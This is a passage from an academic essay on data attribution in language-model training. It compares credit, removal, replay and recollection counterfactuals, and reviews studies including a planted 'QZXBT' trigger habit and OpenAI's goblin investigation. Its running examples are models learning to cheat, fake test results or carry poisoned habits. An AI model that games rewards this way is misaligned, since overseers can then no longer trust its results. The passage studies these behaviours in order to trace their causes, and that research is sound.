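Premise 2 is defensible as the claim that how an effect came about and what would have happened otherwise are two separate questions. Philosophers still disagree about whether production alone is enough to make something a cause. Their disagreement affects what an investigator may say about a training example with high credit, but only if the credit measures production.

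### Whether credit measures production

For premise 3 to be true, an example should at least have positive credit exactly when it is a producer of the final result. A further difficulty is that credit varies in size and can be negative, while Hall's relation either holds or doesn't.

Each step's credit is a small counterfactual, but that doesn't prevent credit from measuring production. Hall's own definition of production also depends on what would have followed if only certain events had occurred. Whether credit measures production depends on whether the steps connect an example to the final model.

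In the enabling case, A produced the value of $v$, which helped produce B's update and the final output. By Transitivity, A is a producer of the result, but its credit is zero.

Saying that A only removed an obstacle, as Billy did when he shot down the fighter, does not justify the zero. A small example of double prevention in training shows why. A model already has a habit, represented by $w = 1$, and a second parameter $v$ is also 1. The target loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and the learning rate is 1. A corrective example C has the loss $\tfrac12(vw)^2$, and would move both parameters to 0 and remove the habit. But training first uses an example A with the loss $\tfrac12 v^2$, which sets $v$ to 0, so C's gradients are zero and the habit remains.

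A gets no credit here because it never changed $w$, yet its removal effect is 0.5. If credit measures production, zero is the right answer, since A only prevented C from stopping the habit. But the early example in the enabling case has the same credit and removal effect, even though it supplied one of the two factors multiplied to give the output. In-run credit therefore can't distinguish helping to build a behaviour from protecting one that already exists, even when compared with the removal effect.

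Hall does accept that whether something counts as production or double prevention can depend on the level of description. A component that fires when it receives two signals may, on closer inspection, work by having one signal block something that would have blocked the other. Large networks contain many connections that suppress activity, so the same could be true of a skill that one set of documents seems to build. This makes it harder to say which documents are producers in a real model. But in the enabling case the output is simply $u$ times $v$, with no hidden mechanism.

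The overwriting case has the opposite problem, because A gets credit for a change that B reverses before C makes it again. A produced the temporary fall in loss but not the final model's low loss, because B broke the process that led from A. The credits still add up to the total change in loss.

Both failures arise because the target's loss is a measurement of the parameters, and the update rule never uses it unless the target is also in the training data. Lewis gives the example of a barometer, whose reading depends on the air pressure but doesn't control it. Over a week the daily changes in the reading add up to the total change, but Monday's reading doesn't cause Tuesday's. Similarly, the parameters carry the effect of one update into the next, and the loss doesn't. In the enabling case, an example changes the parameters in a way that matters later without changing the loss immediately.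 In the overwriting case, the example changes the loss immediately, but later updates erase its effect. In-run credit counts only the immediate effect of each update on the loss and leaves out the effects that come through later updates.

This also affects how well credit satisfies Intrinsicness. In one respect credit satisfies it better than the removal effect does, because nothing that happens after an update can change the credit for it. Similarly, Suzy's throw remains a cause whether or not Billy's rock is on the way. But Hall's thesis is about a whole process leading to an effect, and that process includes whether A's push is still there at the end, which credit does not reflect.

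Credit also varies with the batch, as the grouping case showed. This need not violate Intrinsicness, because the other example in A's batch is a joint cause of the same update and so is part of the process. But the equal division of credit comes from the symmetry axiom, and there is no further fact about which half of the movement A produced. The difficulty is greater with Adam, because the formula also divides credit for momentum from earlier steps.

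The choice of target is partly harmless, because different targets are different effects and an example may cause one without causing the other. McDonnell discusses the claim that the tennis player McEnroe's tension caused him to serve awkwardly, which people accept while denying that it caused him to serve. Similarly, an example might cause a model to fake test results in a certain format without causing it to fake them at all. The choice becomes a problem when two measures both seem to describe the same learning but give different answers. If the target in the enabling case were $v$ instead of the output, A would get all the credit for the change in $v$. An investigator who measures only the finished behaviour will tend to miss whatever was necessary for it but didn't yet produce any of it.

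The best reply to all this is that in-run credit, with the plain update rule and exact differences in loss, records exactly how far the measured quantity moved at each step and which batch moved it. If an example's update didn't rely on what the model had learned from other data, and later training left its effect in place, then positive credit does identify the example as a producer. The redundancy case meets both conditions, because A's update didn't rely on earlier data and training on B didn't undo its effect. Credit therefore identifies A as a producer, which the removal effect can't do because removing A changes nothing.

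It is unclear how often real training meets these conditions. Nearly everything a language model learns late in training relies on it having already learned language. An investigator can take an earlier checkpoint as given and ask only what happened after it, just as people asking what started a fire take the oxygen for granted. But Lewis and Hall both want the oxygen to count as a cause, and training after the checkpoint can also enable later learning. Even the poisoned documents may not be independent, since the smallest set of them failed to plant the backdoor. The early ones may have prepared the model for the later ones, in which case the later ones would get too much credit.

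Overwriting is also easier for an investigator to detect than enabling. Overwriting often shows up as negative credit for a later update, but enabling may not show up at all. An example with zero credit may have had no effect, or it may have been necessary for the model to learn the behaviour.

Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about training. The argument does support the claim that an example with positive exact credit helped cause a change in the target measure at the step where training used it. To show that the example also helped produce the final behaviour, an investigator has to follow that change through the parameters to the end of the run.

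## Reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data

A run-fixed removal effect assumes that the later batches would have been the same without the occurrence. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the rollouts in those batches, and it would have generated different ones if it had skipped the occurrence.

### Replay and recollection

Suppose a coding model happens on a shortcut at step 100 of a run, and by step 5,000 it takes the shortcut on most tasks. An investigator wants to know what would have happened without the rollout at step 100. A replay removes that rollout and trains on all the later ones as recorded. Thousands of those take the shortcut, so the changed model learns it from them even if it would never have produced them itself. A re-collection also removes the rollout, but has the changed model generate new rollouts from then on. The model might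 find the shortcut again at step 300, or it might never find it.

The same choice arises when the suspected cause is a whole environment. A replay leaves out that environment's rollouts but keeps those from all the others, which came from a model that had already trained in the suspected environment. If that model had carried the habit over to other tasks, the replayed model would learn it from the rollouts on those tasks.

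*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) defines both counterfactuals exactly by giving each occurrence a weight, which is 1 in the real run. At a weight of 0, the model still produces the rollout and the grader still scores it, but the model doesn't learn from it. Everything up to that point stays as it was. Because the model samples at random, a recollection has no single outcome, so Rege averages the target measure over every future that could have followed. The recollection effect is the difference between this average and the same average for the unchanged model. It therefore starts from the history of one run, but neither average has to match the deployed model's value on the target measure.

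If the later data don't depend on the model, changing an occurrence's weight can't make any future more or less likely. The recollection effect then equals the average replay effect, and for one recorded future it equals the run-fixed removal effect. This is why researchers studying fixed datasets never needed to distinguish the recollection effect from the replay effect.

### A bandit in which the effects have opposite signs

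A bandit is one of the simplest problems in reinforcement learning. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a reward, with a probability that depends on the arm. Rege proves that replay and recollection can disagree even about the sign of an effect, with only two arms and two rounds. (The paper's informal explanation has a learner that pulls the worse arm and corrects itself after getting nothing, but under its update rule a reward of zero changes nothing. The proof in the appendix uses a rewarded pull.)

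Let $p$ be the learner's probability of pulling arm 1. After a reward of 1, the update adds $\eta/p$ to the logit $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ if the learner pulled arm 1 and subtracts $\eta/(1-p)$ if it pulled arm 0. A reward therefore has a larger effect when the pull was unlikely.

The learner starts at $p = 0.25$, pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. A step size of 0.275 takes $p$ to 0.5. The proof requires the step size in the second round to be above 1 and arm 0 to be nearly as good as arm 1. We can use a step size of 1.5, where arm 1 always gives a reward and arm 0 gives one 90% of the time. The target measure is the final $p$, and a higher value means a better policy because arm 1 is the better arm.

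| Second round | Chance in the real run | Chance without the first update | Final $p$ in the real run | Final $p$ without the first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1, reward | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Arm 0, reward | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| Arm 0, no reward | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With the first update, $p$ ends at 0.523 on average. Replay without that update keeps the chances from the real run but uses the final values from the last column, which gives 0.528. By this measure, a rewarded pull of the better arm slightly lowered the final $p$. Recollection also uses the changed chances and gives 0.296, so by that measure the same pull raised the final $p$ by 0.227.

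Replay goes wrong because it gives the changed learner a second pull of arm 1 as often as the real learner would have had one. That pull is unlikely for a learner at $p = 0.25$, so when it happens the update rule takes a very large step, raising $p$ to 0.993. If the data are collected again with the changed learner, the pull happens only half as often.

In-run credit comes closer to the recollection effect than replay does here. The first update moved $p$ from 0.25 to 0.5, so its credit is 0.25. The close match is largely a coincidence, since credit ignores how the first update changed both the probability and the size of the second step.

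### The shift in future data

Rege shows exactly what replay leaves out. Let $c$ stand for one possible future, $F(c)$ for the final target measure if the unchanged learner goes through that future, and $\dot Q(c)$ for the rate at which the future's probability rises as the occurrence's weight rises. Then

$$I_{\text{recollection}} = \mathbb{E}[I_{\text{replay}}] + \sum_c \dot Q(c)\, F(c)$$

where each $I$ is the rate at which the target measure changes with the weight. This is the product rule from calculus, because the average outcome is a sum of probabilities times outcomes and the weight affects both. In the bandit, the expected replay term is −0.010 and the second term is 0.236, which add up to 0.226. These rates are close to the effects of removing the first update completely.

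The second term is zero if the occurrence doesn't affect which futures are likely, or if every future leads to the same outcome. It is large when the occurrence shifts probability towards futures with very different outcomes. The term could easily be large for a rollout that introduces a model to a shortcut, since the rollout could make it more likely that many more cheats follow and that training produces a model that cheats.

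### When the records of a run are enough

Rege proves that more replaying would not be enough in general to recover the missing term, even if an investigator knew the probability of every possible future in the real run and could replay every one of them at every weight.

The proof uses a learner whose whole state is one number, $\theta$. In the real run $\theta$ is 0 after the first round, and without the first update it would be −1. The second round produces a 1 with probability $1/(1+e^{-\gamma\theta})$ and a 0 otherwise, and this result becomes the learner's final state. In the real run both results have a probability of one half, whatever the value of $\gamma$. Replays don't depend on $\gamma$ either, because a replay fixes the second result and the final state is that result. But in a recollection without the first update, the chance of a 1 is 2% if $\gamma$ is 4 and 98% if $\gamma$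 is −4, and the investigator can't tell from the replays which is right.

This environment responds to the learner's state in an unknown way. Something similar could happen if developers write new tasks in response to how a model is doing, because there is no record of which tasks they would have written for a different model.

Records can be enough when the model affects its future data only through its own actions, and the investigator knows the probability the model gives to each action. The contexts and rewards may depend on the recorded history, but not on the model's state directly. Training on a fixed list of questions with an automatic grader fits this description well. So does a schedule that picks questions by their recorded success rates. The changed model's probability for a future is then its probability in the real run times

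$$\Lambda = \prod_s \frac{\pi'_s(a_s \mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s \mid x_s)}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi'_s$ are the real and changed models' probabilities of taking action $a_s$ in context $x_s$. The investigator can replay the changed model along each recorded future and weight the outcome by $\Lambda$. This also requires overlap, which means that any future the changed model could produce must have been possible in the real run. A language model that samples from its full distribution gives every text some probability, but a sampling rule that drops unlikely words can break the condition.

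In the bandit, the weight is 0.5 for futures with arm 1 and 1.5 for futures with arm 0, and the weighted average is 0.296, which is the correct value. Computing that average requires all three futures, but a real training run produces only one. Rege's theorem is about what an investigator could work out from the full distribution of possible records, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a single log.

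The weights also become unreliable in long runs. If each round multiplied the weight by 0.5 or 1.5, with equal numbers of each, the weight after 100 rounds would be less than a millionth, although the average weight over all possible runs is 1. A few very rare runs would determine almost the whole estimate. Removing one rollout from a large run should keep the factors much closer to 1, but removing an environment may not.

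### Small steps

The bandit's second step was very large. Rege also proves, for bandits of this kind, that small steps bring replay and recollection together. Suppose $p$ always stays between $c$ and $1-c$, and no step size is above $c/(1-c)$. For an occurrence at round $t$ of $T$, the difference between the recollection influence and the expected replay influence is at most

$$\frac{L\,(T-t)}{16c^3}\;\eta_t \sum_{u=t+1}^{T} \eta_u$$

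where $L$ limits how steeply the target measure depends on $p$. In the two-round example $p$ starts at 0.25, so the condition would allow a step size of at most one third, far below 1.5.

With a constant step size $\eta$, the bound is proportional to $\eta^2(T-t)^2$. For a fixed number of rounds, halving the step size cuts the bound to a quarter, while the influence of a single occurrence typically falls only by half, so replay becomes relatively more accurate. But a developer who halves the step size may need twice as many rounds to reach the same performance, and then the bound doesn't shrink.

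### RL-IF and its two terms

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) take a practical approach to the problem. They work with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that alternates between gathering a buffer of records and making several updates on it. Each record contains an action, the state in which the model took it, and an estimate of how much better than average the action turned out. They want to know RL-LOO, a recollection effect defined as the change in the final target measure when training skips one occurrence and later sampling responds to the omission.

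RL-IF estimates this by following the gap $d$ between the parameters of the two runs, as the run-fixed method does. If the gradients in a batch are summed, each update in a later round changes the gap to

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t K_t)\, d_t - \eta_t \sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla \ell(w_t, x)\, \big( \nabla \log \pi(x) \cdot d_0 \big)$$

where $d_0$ is the gap at the start of the round, when the model gathered the buffer, and $\pi(x)$ is the probability it then gave to the action in record $x$. The first term is the optimization effect, the same as in the run-fixed calculation. The second is the sampling effect. The product in brackets measures how much more likely the gap makes each record, and the formula gives more weight to the gradients of records that become more likely.

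*Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, kept the rollout buffers fixed to study only the optimization effect. It reported that its predictions correlated strongly with the results of retraining on those buffers. Liu and colleagues tested whether accounting for the sampling effect improves predictions when the buffers can change. They trained two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, for two consecutive rounds. For each robot, they drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained 32 times without each subset, and let the changed model gather new rollouts. The table gives the linear datamodeling scores, averaged over three seeds.

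| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimization effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

Adding the sampling effect made almost no difference. Following the gap through later updates did help, since TracIn, which doesn't do this, scored much lower. But even the best score leaves most of the variation between subsets unexplained. Part of the problem may be noise, because the robots' experience varies a lot from one retraining run to the next. The removals were also large (a single round gathers 4,096 records under the settings Liu and colleagues list for both robots), and first-order estimates tend to be worse for large changes.

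In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe a case in which the sampling effect seems to matter, a small grid game called FrozenLake. They removed single occurrences over two rounds and estimated the effects from 256 retraining runs. The correlation between predictions and measured effects was 0.69 with both terms, 0.46 with the optimization term alone, and 0.54 with TracIn. The ranking is uncertain because the 0.46 and 0.54 figures have standard errors of about 0.16. A plausible reason for the difference is that the learning rate for FrozenLake was 50 times that for the robots, and the loss had much less curvature. The ratio they use to gauge the sampling effect was about 500 times as large for FrozenLake as for HalfCheetah, and nearly 20,000 times as large as for Ant.

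### What two rounds can show

The theory and the experiments conflict less than they seem to. Rege's bandit shows how badly replay can fail when steps are very large. The robot experiments used a learning rate of 0.0001, and a changed model could gather different data in only one later round. The small-step theorem covers only bandits, but it suggests that the sampling effect in such a test should be small.

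Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much the sampling effect can add over many rounds. Its size relative to the optimization effect is at most $(eH)^\alpha - 1$, where $H$ is the number of later rounds and $\alpha$ depends on the size of the gradients, the curvature and the learning rate. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, the bound would be 18% for two rounds and 111% for 650, which is about how many times a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's gathers new rollouts. For a run of that length, the theorem wouldn't rule out a sampling effect as large as the optimization effect. It also assumes that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the occurrence, which is not how developers usually train.

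RL-IF's sampling term is also incomplete. In practice, it uses only the probability of each action in the state where the model took it. For a robot, a different policy also leads to different states, which the estimate omits. This is less of a problem for a language model answering a single question, because the state is just the prompt and the text the model has written so far.

A toy example shows how small steps can add up over a long run. In each round, a model either cheats and gets a reward of 1 or tries honestly and gets 0. Let $p$ be its probability of cheating. Each cheat raises the logit of $p$ by $0.01(1-p)$, and honest attempts leave it unchanged. If the model starts by cheating 1% of the time and we ignore chance variation, it reaches 50% after about 10,800 rounds.

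Suppose training skips the first cheat. In a replay, all the later cheats happen in the same rounds as before, and after 10,800 rounds the model cheats 49.9% of the time. In a recollection, the model has to find the shortcut again. At a rate of 1% this takes about 100 rounds, so everything afterwards happens 100 rounds late, and at round 10,800 the model cheats 44% of the time. The recollection effect is about 50 times the replay effect. Smaller steps wouldn't change this ratio, because the habit would take correspondingly longer to form.

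But if the run continued until the model cheated 99% of the time, a delay of 100 rounds would hardly matter, and both effects would be close to zero. The sampling effect of a single rollout may therefore be largest when training stops while a habit is still spreading. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, an analysis of simple learning dynamics, calls this kind of pattern "rich-get-richer". Real training has many more ways to find a shortcut and many more rollouts per round, so any one discovery matters less. Liu and colleagues say that when sampling effects dominate is an open question, and answering it would require re-collecting rollouts over many rounds.

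### Attribution within one round

Another way to deal with changing data is to assign credit within a single round, before the model generates new data. In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) score the records in one PPO buffer by their effect on the updates made from that buffer. They sum TracIn scores over that round only, which amounts to in-run credit for part of a run.

One of their targets is the log-probability of a given action in a given state. The other is a proxy for the model's total reward. To compute it, they multiply each action's log-probability by an estimate of how much better than average the action was, then average the results over a sample of the model's own actions.

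In FrozenLake, the records that most hindered learning, according to the scores, often had estimates with the wrong sign, such as a high estimate for a bad move. In a driving simulator, Hu and colleagues tracked how the model learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had a good estimate or another action had a bad one. Later, they tended to come from similar traffic situations, so the model seemed to be learning when to slow down. When the researchers deleted the records with negative scores from one buffer and repeated that round of training, the model's test results generally improved.

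Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation". They attribute this partly to TracIn, but mainly to the difficulty of tracing causes when the data and the model depend on each other. That second problem doesn't arise within a round, because the model has already gathered the buffer. Replay and recollection therefore give the same answer about the state at the end of the round. The missing counterfactual concerns what happens after that.

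In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful over a single round but helped over several. They also found that local scores overrated records from late in an episode. When the rollouts were held fixed, TracIn's scores closely matched the results of retraining over one round but not over longer periods, while RL-IF's accuracy fell only slowly up to five rounds.

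A local method can also miss a cause that lies outside the part of the run it covers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, a method limited to recent rollouts found none of the planted cause on any of three seeds, because the cause was in the first 200 steps. This limitation matters less when the goal is to improve the next update. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) uses approximate attribution to filter the buffer during language-model training. The filter that Liu and colleagues built on RL-IF covers at most five rounds at a time.

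Rege offers a way to judge how much a short window leaves out. A changed model could gather its own data for the next $L$ rounds. After that, it would keep training, but on data that follow the same probabilities as in the real run. Setting $L = 0$ gives the expected replay effect, and setting $L$ to all the remaining rounds gives full recollection. The error is the sum of contributions from the rounds after the cut-off. Each contribution is small if the change in the model has faded by then, if the model's data respond little to such a change, or if different data would lead to similar outcomes. In the toy model of cheating, none of these conditions holds for thousands of rounds, so a short window would miss nearly all of the effect.

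### In-run credit for rollouts

In-run credit needs no change for reinforcement learning, because the calculation is the same whether a person or the model wrote the examples. An investigator who has the rollouts, their weights and the checkpoints can work out which updates strengthened a habit, without deciding what a different model would have done.

The credit a rollout gets depends on whether the calculation recomputes the weights for each subset of its group. Under DeepSeek's rule, a lone successful cheat gives each of the 15 failed honest attempts in its group a weight of −0.26. Without the cheat, every weight would be zero and the group would have no effect on the model. The usual credit formula keeps the original weights, so it gives the failures credit for pushing the model away from honest attempts, although they did so only because of the cheat. Recomputing the weights for each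 subset would also give the cheat credit for the effect it had through the failures. Anyone reporting credit for rollouts should state which version they used.

The larger problem is that credit doesn't include an update's effect on which rollouts come next. In the toy model, the first cheat raised the rate of cheating from 1% to 1.01%, so its credit is 0.01 percentage points. A cheat at the halfway point gets about 0.125 points. Yet without the first cheat, the rate at round 10,800 would have been about 6 points lower. Without one of the cheats shortly before that round, it would have been only about 0.125 points lower. Credit ranks the cheats by how much each one raised the rate at the time, which can be almost the reverse of ranking them by how much the final rate depended on each.

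This resembles the enabling case, in which an early example made a later one effective without getting credit for it. In reinforcement learning, the early rollout can also cause the model to generate the later one. An investigator could trace part of this by taking each rollout with high credit and computing credits for a new target, the log-probability of that rollout just before the model generated it. These credits would identify the earlier updates that made the rollout more likely. Repeating the procedure would lead back towards the first cheats. It wouldn't show whether the model would have found the shortcut some other way, and because sampling is random, each link would only be a change in probability.

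## What an investigator may conclude from run-conditioned scores

An investigator starts with a misbehaving model and works backwards to its training. In most experiments, a researcher works forwards, changing something about the training and looking at the models that result. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, 2016) argues that these are different problems, and that even ideal evidence from forward experiments may leave the backward question without a definite answer.

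### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Suppose Ann has a headache and wonders whether aspirin would get rid of it within half an hour. This is a question about the effects of causes, and we can answer it with a good clinical trial. In Dawid and colleagues' example, 30% of patients recover with aspirin and 12% without, so Ann should take it. Now suppose she took it and her headache went away. Whether the aspirin cured her is a question about the causes of effects, and we can't answer it from the trial, because Ann may be one of the people who would have recovered anyway.

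Let $R_1$ be 1 if Ann recovers with aspirin and $R_0$ be 1 if she recovers without it. The probability of causation is the probability that she would not have recovered without aspirin, given that she took it and recovered:

$$PC = P(R_0 = 0 \mid \text{aspirin},\; R_1 = 1)$$

Nobody can observe both $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the same person, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference. The trial only gives the rate for each. Out of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 without, but we don't know how far the two groups overlap. If all 12 are among the 30, aspirin made the difference for 18 of the 30, or 60%. If none are, which would mean that aspirin prevents some recoveries, it made the difference for all 30. So the probability of causation is somewhere between 60% and 100%. The general lower bound is

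$$PC \geq 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

where $RR$ is the risk ratio, the rate with the exposure divided by the rate without it (here 2.5). A risk ratio above 2 therefore guarantees a probability above 50%, which is often enough in a civil court. A ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below 50%.

The same arithmetic applies to training. If a recipe produces a model that fakes test results in 30% of runs when an environment has a loophole, and in 12% when it doesn't, then the probability that the loophole caused a given model's habit is between 60% and 100%. This assumes that the model's run is comparable to the test runs. The assumption is easier to defend for training than for medicine, because a developer can repeat a recipe with new random seeds. Comparing models from different companies is riskier, because a company that buys flawed environments may differ in other ways. *Individual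 Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) gives an example in which ignoring one background factor produces bounds of 0% to 47%, when the correct bounds are 71% to 100%.

Information about how the cause works can narrow the bounds. In another of their examples, the cause acted entirely through an intermediate step, and data on that step narrowed the range from 60–100% to 60–76%. For a loophole, the intermediate step might be whether the model ever exploited it during training.

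### Whether complete records remove the difficulty

A developer can repeat a training run without the suspected data, whereas Ann cannot repeat the same half hour without aspirin. If the dataset is fixed and the developer has kept everything needed to repeat the run, the rerun gives $R_0$ exactly, so the fundamental problem is a practical one for this kind of training.

Repeating a training run exactly is still a considerable practical problem. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can repeat any step and get exactly the same numbers. The "deterministic" setting in ordinary training software guarantees this only on the same machine. Computers round after every addition, and different processors add up long sums in different orders, so the last digits differ. *OPEN-1B* fixes the order for all hardware. Its software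 also calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, instead of taking the next number from a running sequence.

That second feature also helps with counterfactuals. With a running sequence, skipping one draw would shift all the later ones, and the rerun would differ from the original in much more than the missing example. Deleting a document can shift the data in the same way. The OPEN-1B program joins documents end to end and cuts the result into fixed-length pieces, so a deletion would move the boundaries of every later piece. An investigator should therefore leave the document in place and ignore its gradient.

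Exact repeatability made training about five times as expensive. It also makes checking a real run easier than computing a counterfactual one. Donaghy and colleagues published a checkpoint every 100 steps, so many volunteers can each verify a different part of the run. A run without the suspected data has no published checkpoints, so someone has to compute it in order from the point where the data is removed to the end.

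Even from a perfect rerun, an investigator may learn something narrower than they wanted to know. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both with identical data order and random choices. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to make the two networks reach different solutions. This sensitivity faded quickly, and pretrained networks were far more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. The study compared weights, losses and internal representations, so it doesn't show how often habits such as faking test results would change.

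Suppose an investigator removes one early document, and the rerun produces an honest model. Then this run would not have produced the dishonest habit without that document. But removing an unrelated document from the same batch, such as a cake recipe, might also have prevented the habit. To find out whether the document's content mattered, the investigator should also remove some unrelated documents, one at a time, and see how often the habit disappears.

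Reinforcement learning brings back part of the original difficulty, because collecting the data again can give different results each time. The investigator could reuse the original random numbers, but the result would then depend on how the sampling program uses them. Suppose the model took a shortcut with probability 30%, and the changed model would take it with probability 12%. The program assigns each option part of the range from 0 to 1 and draws a number from that range. If the shortcut occupies 0 to 0.3 in the real run and 0 to 0.12 in the rerun, 60% of the draws that led to the shortcut would now lead elsewhere.

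But some programs sort the options by probability first. If the shortcut was the most likely option in the real run and is the least likely in the rerun, its range might move to 0.88 to 1, and none of those draws would select it. The two answers are 60% and 100%, the same as the bounds for aspirin. Both programs give the shortcut the same probability, so the rerun's definite answer depends partly on an arbitrary detail of the software. Averaging over many re-collections avoids this, but it gives only a rate, as a clinical trial does.

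No record can determine what a run should be compared with. Dawid and colleagues describe lawsuits in which tobacco companies could have argued that smokers cost health services less because they die earlier. Courts usually refused to hear this argument, and compared the facts with a world in which people live just as long but in better health. Similarly, an investigator could compare a run that had a flawed environment with one without the loophole, one with other tasks in place of that environment, or a shorter one. These comparisons may give different answers, and the choice among them depends on the purpose of the investigation.

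### A test with a planted habit

In practice, investigators rely on estimated scores, and the most careful test of such scores in reinforcement learning had discouraging results. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Amit Nautiyal planted a habit in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts responsible. The test software, BehaviorTrace, is public.

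Training began with 200 supervised warm-up steps on ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to another, "QZXBT". It continued with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using four rollouts per question and the same kind of group-based weighting as DeepSeek's. During the first 200 of these steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing QZXBT. The rollouts that earned it were the cause that the methods had to find.

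In the first test, Nautiyal ranked all the rollouts with each method and measured what share of the top N had earned the bonus, where N is the total number of bonus rollouts. The table gives this share. The targeted methods, which included TracInCP, compared each rollout's gradient with a gradient for producing QZXBT. The control ranked rollouts by the size of their gradients, without using the habit.

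| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best targeted method | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The targeted methods did more than four times better than chance, but the control, gradient size alone, did better than any of them on two of the three seeds. Groups with equal rewards have no effect under this weighting, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so a large gradient was a sign that the bonus had been applied somewhere in that step. Among the early steps that did change the model, every method was close to chance. This was almost unavoidable, because all the rollouts in a step shared one gradient.

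The second test scored rollouts individually, using the model from step 100. By then 82% to 93% of its answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without the word was improbable for this model. Ranking answers by fluency, the average log-probability of their tokens, therefore detected the habit without using gradients. On seed 2, this ranking placed an answer with QZXBT above one without it 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the direction of the gradient.

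After Nautiyal corrected for fluency, the results depended on the seed. The direction of the gradient beat chance on seeds 1 and 2, and its size beat chance on seeds 0 and 2. A new set of answers from the same model could also reverse a result. On seed 1, the score for direction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A researcher with one run and one set of answers could have reported in good faith either that the gradient beat chance or that it did not.

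Retraining in an earlier, closely matched set-up indicated that the bonus rollouts did matter. Removing them lowered the share of 20 test prompts that produced QZXBT by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect. This is good evidence that the planted cause was real, with some reservations. The earlier runs offered the bonus throughout training and came before Nautiyal began checking for faulty runs. On the first seed, about 65% of the prompts still produced QZXBT without the bonus rollouts, because the warm-up had already taught the model the link.

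### Failure of the estimator and failure of the concept

These results are little evidence against in-run credit, because the methods mostly didn't measure it. The first test gave every rollout in a step the same score. The second scored new answers because the training logs contained only hashes, which are short codes that can't be turned back into the original text. The model never trained on those answers, so they have no in-run credit.

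Another result suggests that the estimators were at fault. Nautiyal computed the gradient for the QZXBT token alone and compared it with two versions of the target. The gradients pointed in similar directions on all three seeds when the target came from real answers in which the word occurred, but their similarity was close to zero or negative when the target placed the word at the start of a made-up reply. The gradients therefore contained some information about the habit, but an unsuitable target could miss it, and the other tokens in a long answer could obscure it.

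Exact credit might not have matched the list of bonus rollouts either. Rollouts without QZXBT may earn some credit, like the failed honest attempts in a group with only one cheat. A rollout that contains QZXBT but didn't qualify for the bonus can earn negative credit, because its negative weight pushes the model away from the word. The test measures how well a method finds the planted reward, so a method could measure credit correctly and still do badly.

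An investigator can tell the two kinds of failure apart by measuring the target just before and just after some of the actual updates. If the scores don't predict those changes, the estimator is inaccurate. If the scores do predict them, but removing the high-scoring rollouts leaves the habit in place, then the scores are correct and the investigator needs a removal effect instead. The warm-up is a likely source of the second problem, because credit that starts with the reinforcement learning leaves it out even though the habit depended on it, much as in the enabling case.

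### The goblins, link by link

OpenAI's investigation into why its models mentioned goblins so often shows how a company argues for a cause in practice. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" became 52% more common. The timing suggested that something about the new model was responsible, but it wasn't enough to identify the specific cause.

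The first lead was a setting that gave ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent with the setting as without it. This is strong evidence about the effect of the prompt in use, but little evidence about training, because the prompt instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world, and a model without any special training might mention goblins in response.

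OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Of all the evidence in the post, this is closest to in-run credit. The difference in reward indicates which way the updates pushed, so it supports a claim of production. Even if the goblin answers scored well because they were wittier, an update reinforces the whole answer, including the goblins. However, the post doesn't report how much any update changed the rate of goblins, and the 76.2% is a share of datasets, not the size of an effect.

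The reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without the prompt. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other. That is plausible, but any other part of the training that encouraged goblins everywhere would have produced the same parallel growth.

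A search of the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 then found many examples with goblins and gremlins. OpenAI suggests a loop in which rewarded outputs become training data, which makes the next model more likely to write about goblins. Through such a loop, training one model could help produce the behavior in the next. The search does not show how much these examples contributed to the behavior.

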